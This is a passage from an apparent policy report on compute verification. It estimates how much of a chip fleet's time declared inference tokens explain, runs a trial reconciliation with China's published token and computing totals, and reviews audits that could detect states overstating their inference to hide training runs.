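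The figures also give a model FLOP utilization (MFU). The chips processed 434 billion uncached tokens at about 74 billion FLOP each, for a model with 37 billion active parameters. That is 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, or 21% of the chips' 16-bit peak capacity. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, and MFU against the 8-bit peak is about 10%. Users received only 20 to 22 tokens a second, which suggests large batches, and a company selling faster answers would have a lower MFU.

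At 21% utilization, well above the 8% to 15% assumed for the example fleet, the example state's declared tokens would take about 27 million of its 72 million chip-hours. The remaining 63% of chip-hours would be unexplained.

DeepSeek runs inference on all its nodes at the daytime peak, then moves some of them to research and training at night, when traffic is light. If the pool was the 278 nodes in use at the peak, it had 53,376 chip-hours that day, of which serving used 82% and left 9,840 free for other work. At the 40% MFU assumed for covert training, those spare hours would provide 1.4 × 10²² FLOP a day, so reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 70 days. In the example fleet, the same 18% spare share would be 13 million chip-hours a month, enough for 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

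This is one company's account of 24 hours spanning a Thursday and Friday, so it does not show how far traffic drops at weekends. DeepSeek also used the figures to advertise its efficiency, calculating a theoretical profit margin of 545%. Other operators are probably somewhat less efficient.

### Rarely used models

A cloud company that hosts hundreds of models finds it harder to keep its chips busy than DeepSeek, which served two popular ones. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study by Peking University and Alibaba, analysed 167.6 million requests to 779 models on Alibaba's cloud. The least popular 94% of the models received 1.35% of the requests but held about 5,300 of the roughly 30,000 GPUs (17.7%). Those GPUs averaged fewer than 0.2 requests a second each, although a GPU serving one busy model can handle several a second.

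The waste arises because a request lasts much longer than it takes to arrive. In the study's example, each of 100 models gets a request about every 27 seconds and takes about 17 seconds to answer it. If requests arrive at random, the share of models busy at any moment is

1 − e^(−λT)

where λ is the number of requests a second for each model and T is the time to answer one. This comes to about 46%. Earlier software could switch a chip to another model only when a request ended, so 46 models needed about 46 chips. Yet all 100 models together received only 3.7 requests a second, which one or two chips might handle if the requests were all for the same model.

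Xiang and colleagues' system, Aegaeon, can switch models part-way through an answer, so one chip can serve up to seven models. Alibaba used it for 47 models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and the number of chips needed fell from 1,192 to 213. Average utilisation over 70 hours was 48.1%, compared with 13.3–33.9% before, depending on the model. Monitoring tools usually report utilisation as the share of time a chip is running anything, so these figures are closer to occupancy than to MFU.

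Even with Aegaeon, the chips were idle about half the time. Alibaba deliberately keeps spare chips to handle peaks and failures. Popular models need a reserve too. Requests for one large model, on a cluster of more than 2,000 GPUs, arrived in bursts that sometimes exceeded the capacity set aside for it. *Prism*, by Yu, Qiao and colleagues, including engineers from ByteDance and Alibaba, also starts from the need to keep models available, so the problem probably affects most companies that host many models.

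Alibaba's saving exposes a weakness in the token balance. The 47 models answered the same requests before and after the change, so the declared tokens, installed chips and unexplained chip-hours would all have been the same. But the spare time changed from short gaps on chips that were holding a model ready to 979 free chips. Only the free chips would be much use for a large training run, so a verifier needs to know how the idle time is distributed as well as how much there is. DeepSeek's night-time capacity would also be useful for such a run, because the company moves whole nodes at a time.

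### Chips without customers or power

Some chips are not used at all. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025, citing two Chinese outlets, that up to 80% of China's newly built computing capacity was unused. Many of the data centres were in remote provinces, where power is cheap but users are far away. That figure is a press estimate of the worst case and covers only new capacity. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company had chips in stock that it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power.

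The more recent evidence suggests a shortage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending was not buying enough computing to meet demand. In June Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described demand for tokens as growing much faster than supply. Large numbers of working data centres sitting unused are therefore less likely in 2026 than in early 2025, at least in the countries where the leading AI companies buy their computing. Chips can still sit idle during a shortage if they are reserved for rarely used models, as at Alibaba, or installed in a data centre without power.

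Fast-growing fleets have idle chips because new ones take time to install and test. Li estimated for Epoch AI that the world's 8-bit inference capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, or about 8% a month. If a fleet grows at that rate, a one-month delay leaves nearly 8% of the chips it has received idle, and a three-month delay leaves 21%. Some companies grow faster. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold. At Anthropic's fourfold rate, a one-month delay leaves 11% of the chips idle.

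Companies also commit to capacity before they have customers for it. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic has chip contracts worth $800 billion, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that its customers can leave at any time. If demand slowed, the company would still have to pay for idle chips, and a verifier would see a purely commercial increase in the capacity that declared traffic doesn't explain.

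### Research and training inside AI companies

Companies that develop models use much of their computing for purposes other than serving customers, and most of that computing is not idle. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives Anthropic's bill for the first half of 2026. Downing reports that most of it went to research and development, and that an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. The table adds figures that Epoch AI collected from press reports and company filings. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* presents the same data for the two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

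| Company | Research and development | Serving customers | Share for serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than a third | under 33% |
| MiniMax | $0.14 billion | $0.04 billion | 22% |
| Z.ai | $0.18 billion | $0.01 billion | 5% |

The 2025 figure for Anthropic is less reliable than the 2026 one because Epoch AI worked out the cost of serving from a reported profit margin. This makes the comparison between the two years rough, but serving customers took less than half in every row.

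Suppose the example fleet belonged to a developer that used a third of its chip-hours to serve customers and the rest on research. If the state declared only customer traffic, 48 million of the 72 million chip-hours would be unexplained, enough for about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, even if the developer had broken no rule. To account for them, the state would have to enter the research under other declared work, which would then be the largest entry in the balance.

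Little of that research is the kind of training run that a treaty would cap. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs that produced released models took 9.6% of research spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The MiniMax estimate depends heavily on one video model, whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million.

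An agreement that capped large runs would still permit many of these experiments. The verifier would then have to check that none of thousands of small jobs was part of a large run. Research chips also stand idle more often than chips on a final run, because researchers wait between runs, debug code and restart failed jobs. Denain and Wu measured spending and warn that research may account for a smaller share of FLOP than of money.

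They also assume an MFU of only 15–35% for pre-training on H800s, which have slower links than H100s. At 25%, a covert run would need 1.6 times as many chip-hours as at the 40% assumed in the example, so unexplained hours on such chips would allow less training than the example implies.

These companies are all specialists, and most of the world's AI chips belong to or serve others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half. The rest includes the fleets of cloud companies and of businesses that run models for themselves. Apart from Alibaba's study, there is little public evidence of how busy those chips are.

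### Agents with no outside users

AI companies' software agents now write code and run experiments, and the tokens they use never reach a customer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. This use is likely to grow, because the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours unaided in October, up from 23% in March.

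List prices give only rough limits on chip time. If the whole $2,400 a day paid for chips rented at $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek used in its calculation, each researcher would occupy 50 chips around the clock. If the list price were instead about 6.5 times cost, the ratio DeepSeek calculated for its own service, each would occupy about eight. A thousand researchers at that level of use would need roughly 8,000 to 50,000 chips.

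Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) lists the division of compute as one of three things Anthropic thinks the public should be able to track. Citing it, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research took about 12% of the company's research compute in the week of 13–20 July. Research takes more than half of Anthropic's compute, so that is at least 6% of the total. The figure may include experiments that the agents started as well as the tokens they wrote. In the example fleet, 6% is 4.3 million chip-hours, enough for about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training.

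If a state counts only tokens served to users, its honest internal use will look like missing capacity. Counting internal tokens too avoids this, but the number of users then no longer helps a verifier check the total, because a few thousand employees can use as many tokens as millions of customers. Customers leave evidence outside the company, such as bills, accounts and traffic on public networks. With internal use, the developer is both the supplier and the customer, so a verifier has to rely on the company's own logs and on recomputation. Some internal inference also produces rollouts that are used directly in training.

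Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a company log that could separate these uses. Each entry would record a job's GPU-hours, chip type, model and user, and classify it as research, external inference, internal inference or monitoring. They designed the log to check whether companies were slowing down their research, but a state could add up the same entries for its declaration. They argue that the basic version would not be robust enough against a company determined to cheat, and that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, which is also the estimate for internal use in the example fleet.

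### A range for occupancy

These sources support a rough range for the share of installed chip-hours occupied by serving outside users. The table multiplies together factors for the main causes of spare capacity. The share of chips with rarely used models and how busy those chips are come from Alibaba, and 82% is DeepSeek's daily average as a share of its peak. The installation factors use delays of three months, one month and none, and the 8% monthly growth given above. The figures for repair and reserve, and the 60% in the low column, are assumptions.

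| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that are installed and powered | 79% | 92% | 100% |
| Working chips not under repair or in reserve | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Share of those chips with rarely used models | 18% | 18% | 0% |
| Occupancy of chips with rarely used models | 13% | 24% | – |
| Occupancy of the other chips, averaged over the day | 60% | 82% | 82% |
| Occupancy of the whole fleet by serving | 33% | 59% | 78% |

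Working inference fleets are roughly 30% to 80% busy, with about 60% as the central figure. The upper end is generous because it counts DeepSeek's nodes as busy whenever they were assigned to the service. A new data centre without customers could be far below 30%. Operators that run research in quiet hours, as DeepSeek does, will have much higher total occupancy, but the research does not appear in their token counts.

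In the example fleet, this range leaves between 16 and 48 million chip-hours that are not used for serving in an ordinary month. At 40% MFU, that is enough for between 2.3 × 10²⁵ and 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, so even the busiest honest fleet in the range has room for two runs at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. At an MFU of 10%, the state could not explain 16.4 million chip-hours, or 23% of the fleet. That is about as little idle time as an honest operator could hope for.

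If the verifier treats any remainder large enough for a 10²⁵ FLOP run as suspicious, it will accuse every state with a fleet of that size, so the test can't distinguish honest states from dishonest ones. The remainder also depends on fleet size, and at the central level of occupancy, a fleet of 10,000 chips has enough spare hours for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP but not 10²⁵.

Crediting only proven idle time, as the balance does, is better than subtracting a normal allowance. An allowance of, say, 40% would stop the false accusations, but it would also let every state leave 29 million chip-hours a month unexplained, four times what a 10²⁵ run requires. The proof depends on why the chips are idle. For chips awaiting power, a state can show delivery records and the lack of an electricity supply. If it switches off whole nodes at night, the verifier's meters can confirm it. For chips under repair, it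 can show maintenance logs. Idle time is hardest to prove for chips that hold rarely used models, because they have to stay switched on. The state would need to show logs of when each request arrived and ended.

Treating idle chips as suspicious would also change how operators behave. A state that expected questions about spare capacity could avoid them by running pointless inference at night. That would waste electricity and add unwanted tokens to the declaration, making the count a worse guide to what the chips were for.

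## A trial reconciliation from one country's published figures

China suits a trial because its officials publish a daily token total, a user count and the country's total AI computing power. They give few definitions and did not design the figures for verification, so the result can only be rough.

### Two token totals for one month

China's National Data Administration (NDA) reports the country's average daily "token calls". The figure rose from 100 billion in early 2024 to 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to *중국 AI 컴퓨팅 파워 '보편화' 급물살...2년 새 토큰 호출량 1천 배 폭발* (2026), a Korean-language story from the state news agency Xinhua.

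Two published totals for June 2026 differ almost threefold. 人民日报's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026), an article in the party newspaper People's Daily about a software plan from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), gives more than 500 trillion tokens a day. IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026), from the technology site ITHome, reports a figure of more than 175 trillion from the ministry's own research institute, CCID. Neither article explains what its figure covers.

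The lower total fits the NDA's series better. It implies growth of 25% in three months, after 40% in the three months before, while the higher total implies growth of more than 250%. The higher total seems more likely to reflect a wider definition, perhaps one that includes calls inside companies, than a sudden jump in a whole country's usage. Sudden jumps do happen for individual models. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports that Tencent's Hunyuan 3 model drew 68 times as many token calls in its first week as its predecessor.

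Later reports still give conflicting figures. In November the state broadcaster CCTV still gave a figure of more than 500 trillion (第一财经, *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*, 2026), while speakers at a World Internet Conference event still used the March figure of 140 trillion (人民网, *日均词元调用量增长超千倍 我国智能经济增长态势强劲*, 2026). The same month, the NDA's head, Liu Liehong, said the agency still had to improve its standards for metering and billing tokens (每经网, *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景*, 2026).

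The user count doesn't help to choose between the totals, because it puts no useful limit on traffic. ITHome reports more than 700 million users of generative AI, which works out to about 250,000 or 700,000 tokens per user per day, depending on the total. A casual user who asks a few short questions uses about a thousand. Businesses and software agents must therefore account for nearly all the traffic.

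### The computing-power total

MIIT put China's "intelligent computing power" at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June, up 177% in a year. One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026), a Xinhua report on the ministry's press conference, specifies that these are operations on 16-bit numbers. The total reached 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September (第一财经, *工信部：截至9月底，我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS，同比增长146%*, 2026). Both figures are presumably sums of the chips' rated speeds, with no allowance for idle time.

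The ministry also reported a 上架率, the share of rack space that has equipment in it, of 71.4% for all the country's computing facilities. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) translates the term into Korean as an operating rate. A verifier who relied on the translation would assume that 28.6% of the chips were idle, but the figure does not measure how busy the chips are.

An H100 peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the June total equals about 2.21 million H100s. The total at the end of 2025 was 1,590 EFLOPS, according to an NDA speech cited in a reader's comment on a ChinaTalk article. That equals 1.61 million H100s.

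The total grew by about 100 EFLOPS a month in the first half of 2026, by 265 in July, and by only about 70 a month in August and September. 每经网's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026) gives the total after July's increase as 2,450 EFLOPS. Large sites coming online or a change in who was reporting could explain the July jump.

### Independent counts of the chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, is the most detailed public attempt to count China's accelerators. Zakaria added up sales records, company reports and estimates of smuggling, and converted each chip to H100-equivalents by its peak 8-bit performance.

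| Source of computing | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Without the rented chips, which are outside the country, the total is about 1.8 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), or roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. The official 1.61 million is somewhat lower than both, as one would expect if it missed some smuggled chips or excluded chips not yet installed.

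Agreement this close is encouraging, but the independent figures have wide ranges and may be too low. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and the country's infrastructure is opaque. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) estimated that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. If that includes cooling and other equipment, and the chips were mostly H100s, there would be about 1.1 million of them. Newer chips would make the figure higher.

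The growth in the official total is harder to explain than its level. In the first half of 2026 the total rose by the equivalent of 600,000 H100s, which equals two-thirds of the Chinese-made computing in ChinaTalk's count. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Some of the increase may be chips delivered in 2025 and installed later. The rest must have come from imports, smaller Chinese producers or a wider count.

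ChinaTalk also published an estimate by Nick Corvino that starts from demand. He estimated that Chinese inference needs 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously, and divided by 55% to allow for idle time. Adding 128,000 for training gave about 558,000 chips at work. He then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are active at any moment, which gave a total of 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's.

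The match looks like a coincidence. ChinaTalk's demand estimate would be 5.6 million chips if 10% were active and 1.9 million if 30% were. Corvino also converted business traffic at about 0.8 million tokens per H100-hour, while DeepSeek's service handled 17.8 million on similar chips. At his rate, the NDA's 100 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025 would have needed 5.2 million H100s running continuously, more than three times the official stock.

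### The calculation

June 2026 is the latest month with published totals for both tokens and computing power. The calculation is this reference's own, and no Chinese agency has checked it.

1. Capacity: 2.21 million H100s × 24 hours = 53.0 million H100-hours a day.
2. Traffic: 175 trillion or 500 trillion tokens a day, which is 175 million or 500 million batches of a million tokens.
3. Conversion: the low, central and high rates from the benchmarks, applied to DeepSeek's mix of 78% tokens read and 22% written. Those rates are for the GB300, whose peak is about 2.5 times the H100's, so each is multiplied by 2.5. DeepSeek's own measured rate, 0.056 chip-hours per million tokens, is the fourth rate.
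4. Explained share: traffic × conversion rate ÷ capacity.

Idle time and other declared work are both zero, because officials publish neither.

| Conversion rate | H100-hours per million tokens | Capacity explained by 175 trillion tokens a day | Capacity explained by 500 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, low | 0.018 | 6% | 17% |
| DeepSeek, measured | 0.056 | 19% | 53% |
| Benchmarks, central | 0.29 | 97% | 278% |
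| Benchmarks, high | 4.0 | 1,330% | 3,800% |

China cannot have used more than 100% of its chips, so the published totals rule out some of the rates. If domestic chips served all the traffic, the average can't have been higher than 0.106 H100-hours per million tokens for a total of 500 trillion tokens, or 0.30 for 175 trillion. The high benchmark rate comes from fast answers for coding agents, and most of the country's traffic evidently takes far less compute per token.

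The central benchmark rate and the lower total together account for 97% of capacity. A verifier could easily mistake this for a successful reconciliation, but it would leave almost no capacity for research, repairs or periods of low demand, and no large fleet is known to run that way.

DeepSeek's rate is the best central value because it comes from a real Chinese service running on chips similar to the H100. At that rate, 47% of China's capacity is unexplained if the token total is 500 trillion, and 81% if it is 175 trillion. Across all the possible rates, the unexplained share could be anywhere from 0% to 94%.

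The explained share of 53% is well inside the earlier range of about 30% to 80% for ordinary occupancy by serving. The lower total gives 19%, which is below the range, but the national stock includes developers' research chips and new data centres without customers.

The same calculation for the end of 2025, with 100 trillion tokens and 1,590 EFLOPS, leaves 85% unexplained. A drop to 81% by June would be a steady series, but a drop to 47% would be a large change in six months, and the verifier should first ask whether officials had changed how they count tokens.

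At an MFU of 40%, the 47% remainder would be enough for about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training a day, or roughly a hundred runs a month at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. One such run would use about 0.4% of the month's chip-hours, which would be too little to detect in a national total even with any plausible improvement in the token count.

### How far each assumption moves the result

Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps DeepSeek's rate and the official June stock for everything else.

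| Changed assumption | Unexplained, 500 trillion tokens | Unexplained, 175 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 81% |
| Models have 100 billion active parameters, not 37 billion | none | 50% |
| Operators need 75% more chip time than DeepSeek | 7% | 68% |
| 90% of input comes from a cache, and a tenth of tokens are output | 80% | 93% |
| Officials counted every token twice | 74% | 91% |
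| The stock omits 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents | 59% | 86% |
| Chinese-made chips run at half their rated speed | 33% | 77% |
| Each Nvidia H20 serves as many tokens as an H100 | 66% | 88% |
| The tokens include work done on 1.03 million H100-equivalents rented abroad | 64% | 87% |

The remainder depends more on how the tokens are served than on the number of chips. With the higher total, changing the model size or traffic mix can put the remainder anywhere from zero to 80%, while changing the chip stock keeps it between 33% and 66%. With the lower total, no single change brings it below 50%.

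According to the CCTV report, the Mooncake system lets the same hardware handle 75% more requests by using separate chips for reading prompts and writing answers. DeepSeek already separates the two jobs, so an operator that doesn't might need about 75% more chip time for the same traffic.

The cache row is the most relevant to 2026. DeepSeek's mix dates from February 2025, when its users were mostly chatting. Agents take a larger share of their input from caches, which lowers the chip time per token, while larger models raise it. The two effects may roughly cancel, but the official totals would not show whether they do.

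### What the token totals miss or count twice

One request can pass through several companies. At a conference in August, Liu described a supply chain of compute rental firms, model developers, data services and specialist service providers, according to 钛媒体's *国家数据局：词元市场需求呈现爆发式增长* (2026). If a reseller and a model developer both report the same call, the national total counts it twice although only one set of chips did the work, which makes the chips look busier than they are. Calls between the models in an agent's workflow should each be counted, because each takes chip time.

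Private deployments have the opposite effect, because a bank or hospital that runs an open model on its own servers has no obvious reason to report its tokens, although the official stock may include its chips. MIIT said in July that downloads of Chinese open models had passed ten billion worldwide.

Foreign users can distort the balance either way. DeepSeek serves many of them from machines in China, so a total limited to domestic users would omit that work. Xinhua reported in August that Chinese models had led weekly token use for 13 weeks running on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many companies' models. Many of those models are open, so foreign hosts can run them on chips outside China, and counting that traffic would overstate the work done by chips in China.

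The same problem affects capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. The national stock presumably excludes those chips, but a company's token count may include the tokens generated on them. A reader of ChinaTalk argued that rules against exporting Chinese users' data are the main obstacle to using this capacity. If so, the rented chips would mostly serve foreign users, and the cleanest solution would be to leave them out of the chip stock and their tokens out of the traffic count.

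Much AI work isn't measured in text tokens. Companies may charge for video by the second and images by the piece, and if they report tokens, a million video tokens and a million text tokens may need very different amounts of chip time. Recommendation systems rank videos and products around the clock without generating text. Corvino estimated that recommendation systems use 30,000 H100-equivalents and that surveillance, military and industrial applications use 45,000, though he has little confidence in the second figure. Together they would account for about 3% of the June stock.

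### What the computing totals misjudge

The H20, which Nvidia made for China under US export rules, is the clearest example of a chip whose peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to its inference capacity. Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because each does arithmetic much more slowly than an H100. But the H20 reads memory very quickly, which generating tokens requires, and Zakaria considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference.

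He is more doubtful about Chinese-made chips because it is unclear whether they and their software deliver the advertised performance. He also does not subtract worn-out chips from his count, which includes nearly 200,000 A100s, a 2020 model. Some of those may no longer work, and others may be in university laboratories that serve no users.

Mixing number formats causes a simpler error. Dividing the official 16-bit total by the H100's 8-bit speed would halve the stock to 1.1 million chips. The 500 trillion tokens would then need 106% of capacity, and an honest country would seem to have declared more work than its chips could do. Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed for chips without an 8-bit mode, so they count for about half as much as they do in the official total.

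Electricity use could in principle limit these estimates, but the published figure is too broad. The China Electricity Council reported in September that internet data services had used more than 60 billion kilowatt-hours since the start of the year, which averages about 10 gigawatts over eight months. At 700 watts each, doubled for cooling and other equipment, 2.21 million H100s at full load would draw about 3 gigawatts. The reported total is therefore consistent with the chips being either fully busy or mostly idle.

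### Why the remainder is not evidence of a violation

China has signed no agreement that limits AI training, so using the remaining capacity for training would not breach one. Chinese companies train models lawfully and publish many of them. A treaty would normally require a state to declare its permitted research, but this reconciliation has no figure for it.

The share of capacity used for training and research would probably be large, since developers such as Z.ai and MiniMax spent most of their compute budgets on research. CCID reported that the volume of data China used for inference had exceeded the volume used for training for the first time. ITHome's account does not define either volume. If both are measured in tokens and are now about equal, training would still take about three times as much arithmetic.

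Corvino's estimate of training is much smaller, at 298 million H100-hours a year, or only 1.5% of June's capacity. He started from DeepSeek's published training run, raised it by half for likely underreporting, and scaled it up to cover five leading companies, ten mid-sized ones and several state bodies. The estimates are so far apart that a verifier could not tell whether ordinary training accounted for all of the remainder or hardly any of it. Treating 47% of China's chips as a hidden training programme would repeat the misuse of Iraq's missing growth medium as evidence, with much weaker data.

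### The figure that would help most

The most useful addition would be the number of chip-hours that operators assigned to serving the counted tokens. This figure would replace the conversion rate, which depends on guesses about model size, caching and software. If officials published it to within 10% and it came to about half of capacity, its error would make the unexplained share uncertain by about 5 percentage points. At present, uncertainty in the conversion rate alone can move that share from zero to 83%. Analysts could then check the chip-hour figure against the token total, since a false figure might imply an implausible serving speed.

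China may already collect something close to this. According to IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026), Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said in July that a single live database covers 70% of the country's computing resources and shows the NDA the operating status of each centre. It is unclear whether the database separates serving from training.

A short note on what each token total includes would take even less work, and would settle whether to start from 47% or 81%. Regional token counts are also needed to draw up a separate balance for each region. MIIT already divides capacity by region, with 55.9% in the east and 32.6% in the west.

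A single company would make a cleaner trial than a country, because one operator would know both its chips and its traffic. DeepSeek's figures for one day are still the best published example. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes outside estimates of the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. A verifier would need the companies' own figures for the same period to reconcile these estimates with token counts.

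## Checking that declared tokens, models and users are real

The trial with China's figures assumed the official totals were true. A state hiding a training run would have a reason to inflate them, because each declared token accounts for some chip time and a high enough total would leave no chip time unexplained. Nuclear inspectors deal with falsified records by taking their own measurements of containers. The equivalent for tokens is to test individual answers, and researchers have published several such tests since 2025.

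### How a state could overstate its inference

The simplest way to hide other work is to report more tokens than the chips produced. In the example fleet of 100,000 accelerators, the declared 10¹⁴ tokens account for 55.6 million chip-hours at a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of 10%. If an eighth of those tokens were never generated, 6.9 million chip-hours would be free for other work, enough for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run.

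Declaring a larger model than the one that ran has the same effect, because chip time per token rises with the number of active parameters. If the state declared 100 billion active parameters but ran a model with 50 billion, 27.8 million chip-hours would be free for other work even if the token count were accurate, enough for about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Invented users do not enter the balance at all. They matter because they make an inflated token count look plausible.

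Declared work can also be real but have taken less compute than it appears to, for example if the state ran a job once and reported it several times. Baker and colleagues think a declared program that contains unnecessary arithmetic is the hardest case to rule out.

Real but pointless inference is harmless to the balance. If a state had its chips answer questions that nobody had asked, those chips were busy and could not have trained a model in the same hours. The verifier therefore needs to know that the declared model really computed the declared answers, and can mostly ignore whether anyone wanted them. (Answers that the state later uses for training are a separate problem.)

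### Auditing token counts

Customers who pay by the token already face a small version of this problem. The same text can be split into tokens in different ways, so "Morocco" might be one token or three, and the customer sees only the text. A company can therefore charge more by reporting three tokens when the model generated one. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents an audit designed to detect this.

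The auditor sends the company a series of prompts and receives each answer with the tokens that the model supposedly wrote. The auditor must also have the model's probabilities for every possible next token. With these, the auditor makes the model write the same text again several times, blocking any token that would change the text, and estimates how many tokens the model uses for it on average. The evidence from answer number i is

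Eᵢ = reported tokens − expected tokens

For an honest company, E averages zero. The auditor combines the evidence in a running score that starts at 1:

Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ × (1 + λᵢ × Eᵢ)

Here λ sets the weight of each answer. The auditor accuses a company when its score passes 20. An honest company's score does not grow on average, so Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false accusation to 5%, however long the audit lasts. The score of a company that overcounts keeps growing until it passes 20.

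In experiments with Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, the audit caught the overcounting within about 70 answers. The more extra tokens the company adds to each answer, the sooner the audit catches it.

The audit needs only seventy queries, but it covers a small part of what a treaty verifier needs to know. It assumes that the company returned the whole text, so it cannot count hidden reasoning tokens. It also tests only answers to the auditor's own questions, so it cannot detect invented requests, which produce no answers to test. The running score is the most useful part to borrow, because a verifier who checks a state every month for years needs to limit false alarms over the whole period.

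### Running a sample of the work again

Recomputation is a more direct test. It means running the declared work again on trusted hardware. But even when the declaration is true, the two runs do not match exactly. Chips round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order depends on things like how many requests the chip is handling at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even with random sampling switched off.

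Their solution is to fix the randomness. The serving software adds random noise to the scores a model gives each possible next token, then picks the token with the highest result. If the operator and the verifier generate the noise from the same seed, a starting number that determines all of it, they should pick the same token unless two candidates were nearly tied. In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched. When the tokens differed, the verifier measured how far the declared token fell behind its own choice. Rounding causes small gaps, while a different model or different settings cause larger ones.

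Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups. With 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model with weights rounded to 4-bit numbers from the original almost perfectly. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method did poorly on the smallest changes to the 30-billion-parameter model when the verifier had to accept several kinds of hardware as honest. It worked when the verifier used the same chips and software as the operator. A state that declared a model twice the size of the one it ran would presumably be much easier to catch than one that had rounded its model's weights.

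The method adds no work for the operator. The verifier already has the finished answer and can process it in one pass, which is three to five times as fast as generating it. Rechecking one answer in a thousand would therefore take 0.02% to 0.03% of the chip time used to generate all the answers.

A verifier needs a careful rule for accusing a state, because even honest answers produce some mismatches when replayed. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) replayed honest answers from four models. Between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens differed, and between 41% and 87% of answers contained at least one difference. A verifier who treated any mismatch as a violation would accuse nearly every honest operator within a few answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead built a running score like the token audit's and calibrated it on 250 honest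 answers for each model, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. The limit holds only while the model, the serving software and the kind of prompt stay the same, so a verifier would have to recalibrate after every software update, and fleets update often.

### Replaying the work exactly

The noise may be avoidable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that two common serving programs give identical results, down to the last bit, if the verifier reproduces the original chip model, software versions, number format, split of the model across chips, and batch size (the number of requests the chip handled together). Only the batch size normally varies, and recording it takes one extra integer per pass. The exceptions to this bit-exact match were some models with weights compressed to integers, where the software adds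 numbers in whatever order the chip finishes them.

Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact results of four kinds of Nvidia chip. He tested it mostly on single layers of a 4-billion-parameter model, with one full pass through the model, so it is far from a working audit tool. But it suggests that a verifier may not need to own every type of chip that a state uses.

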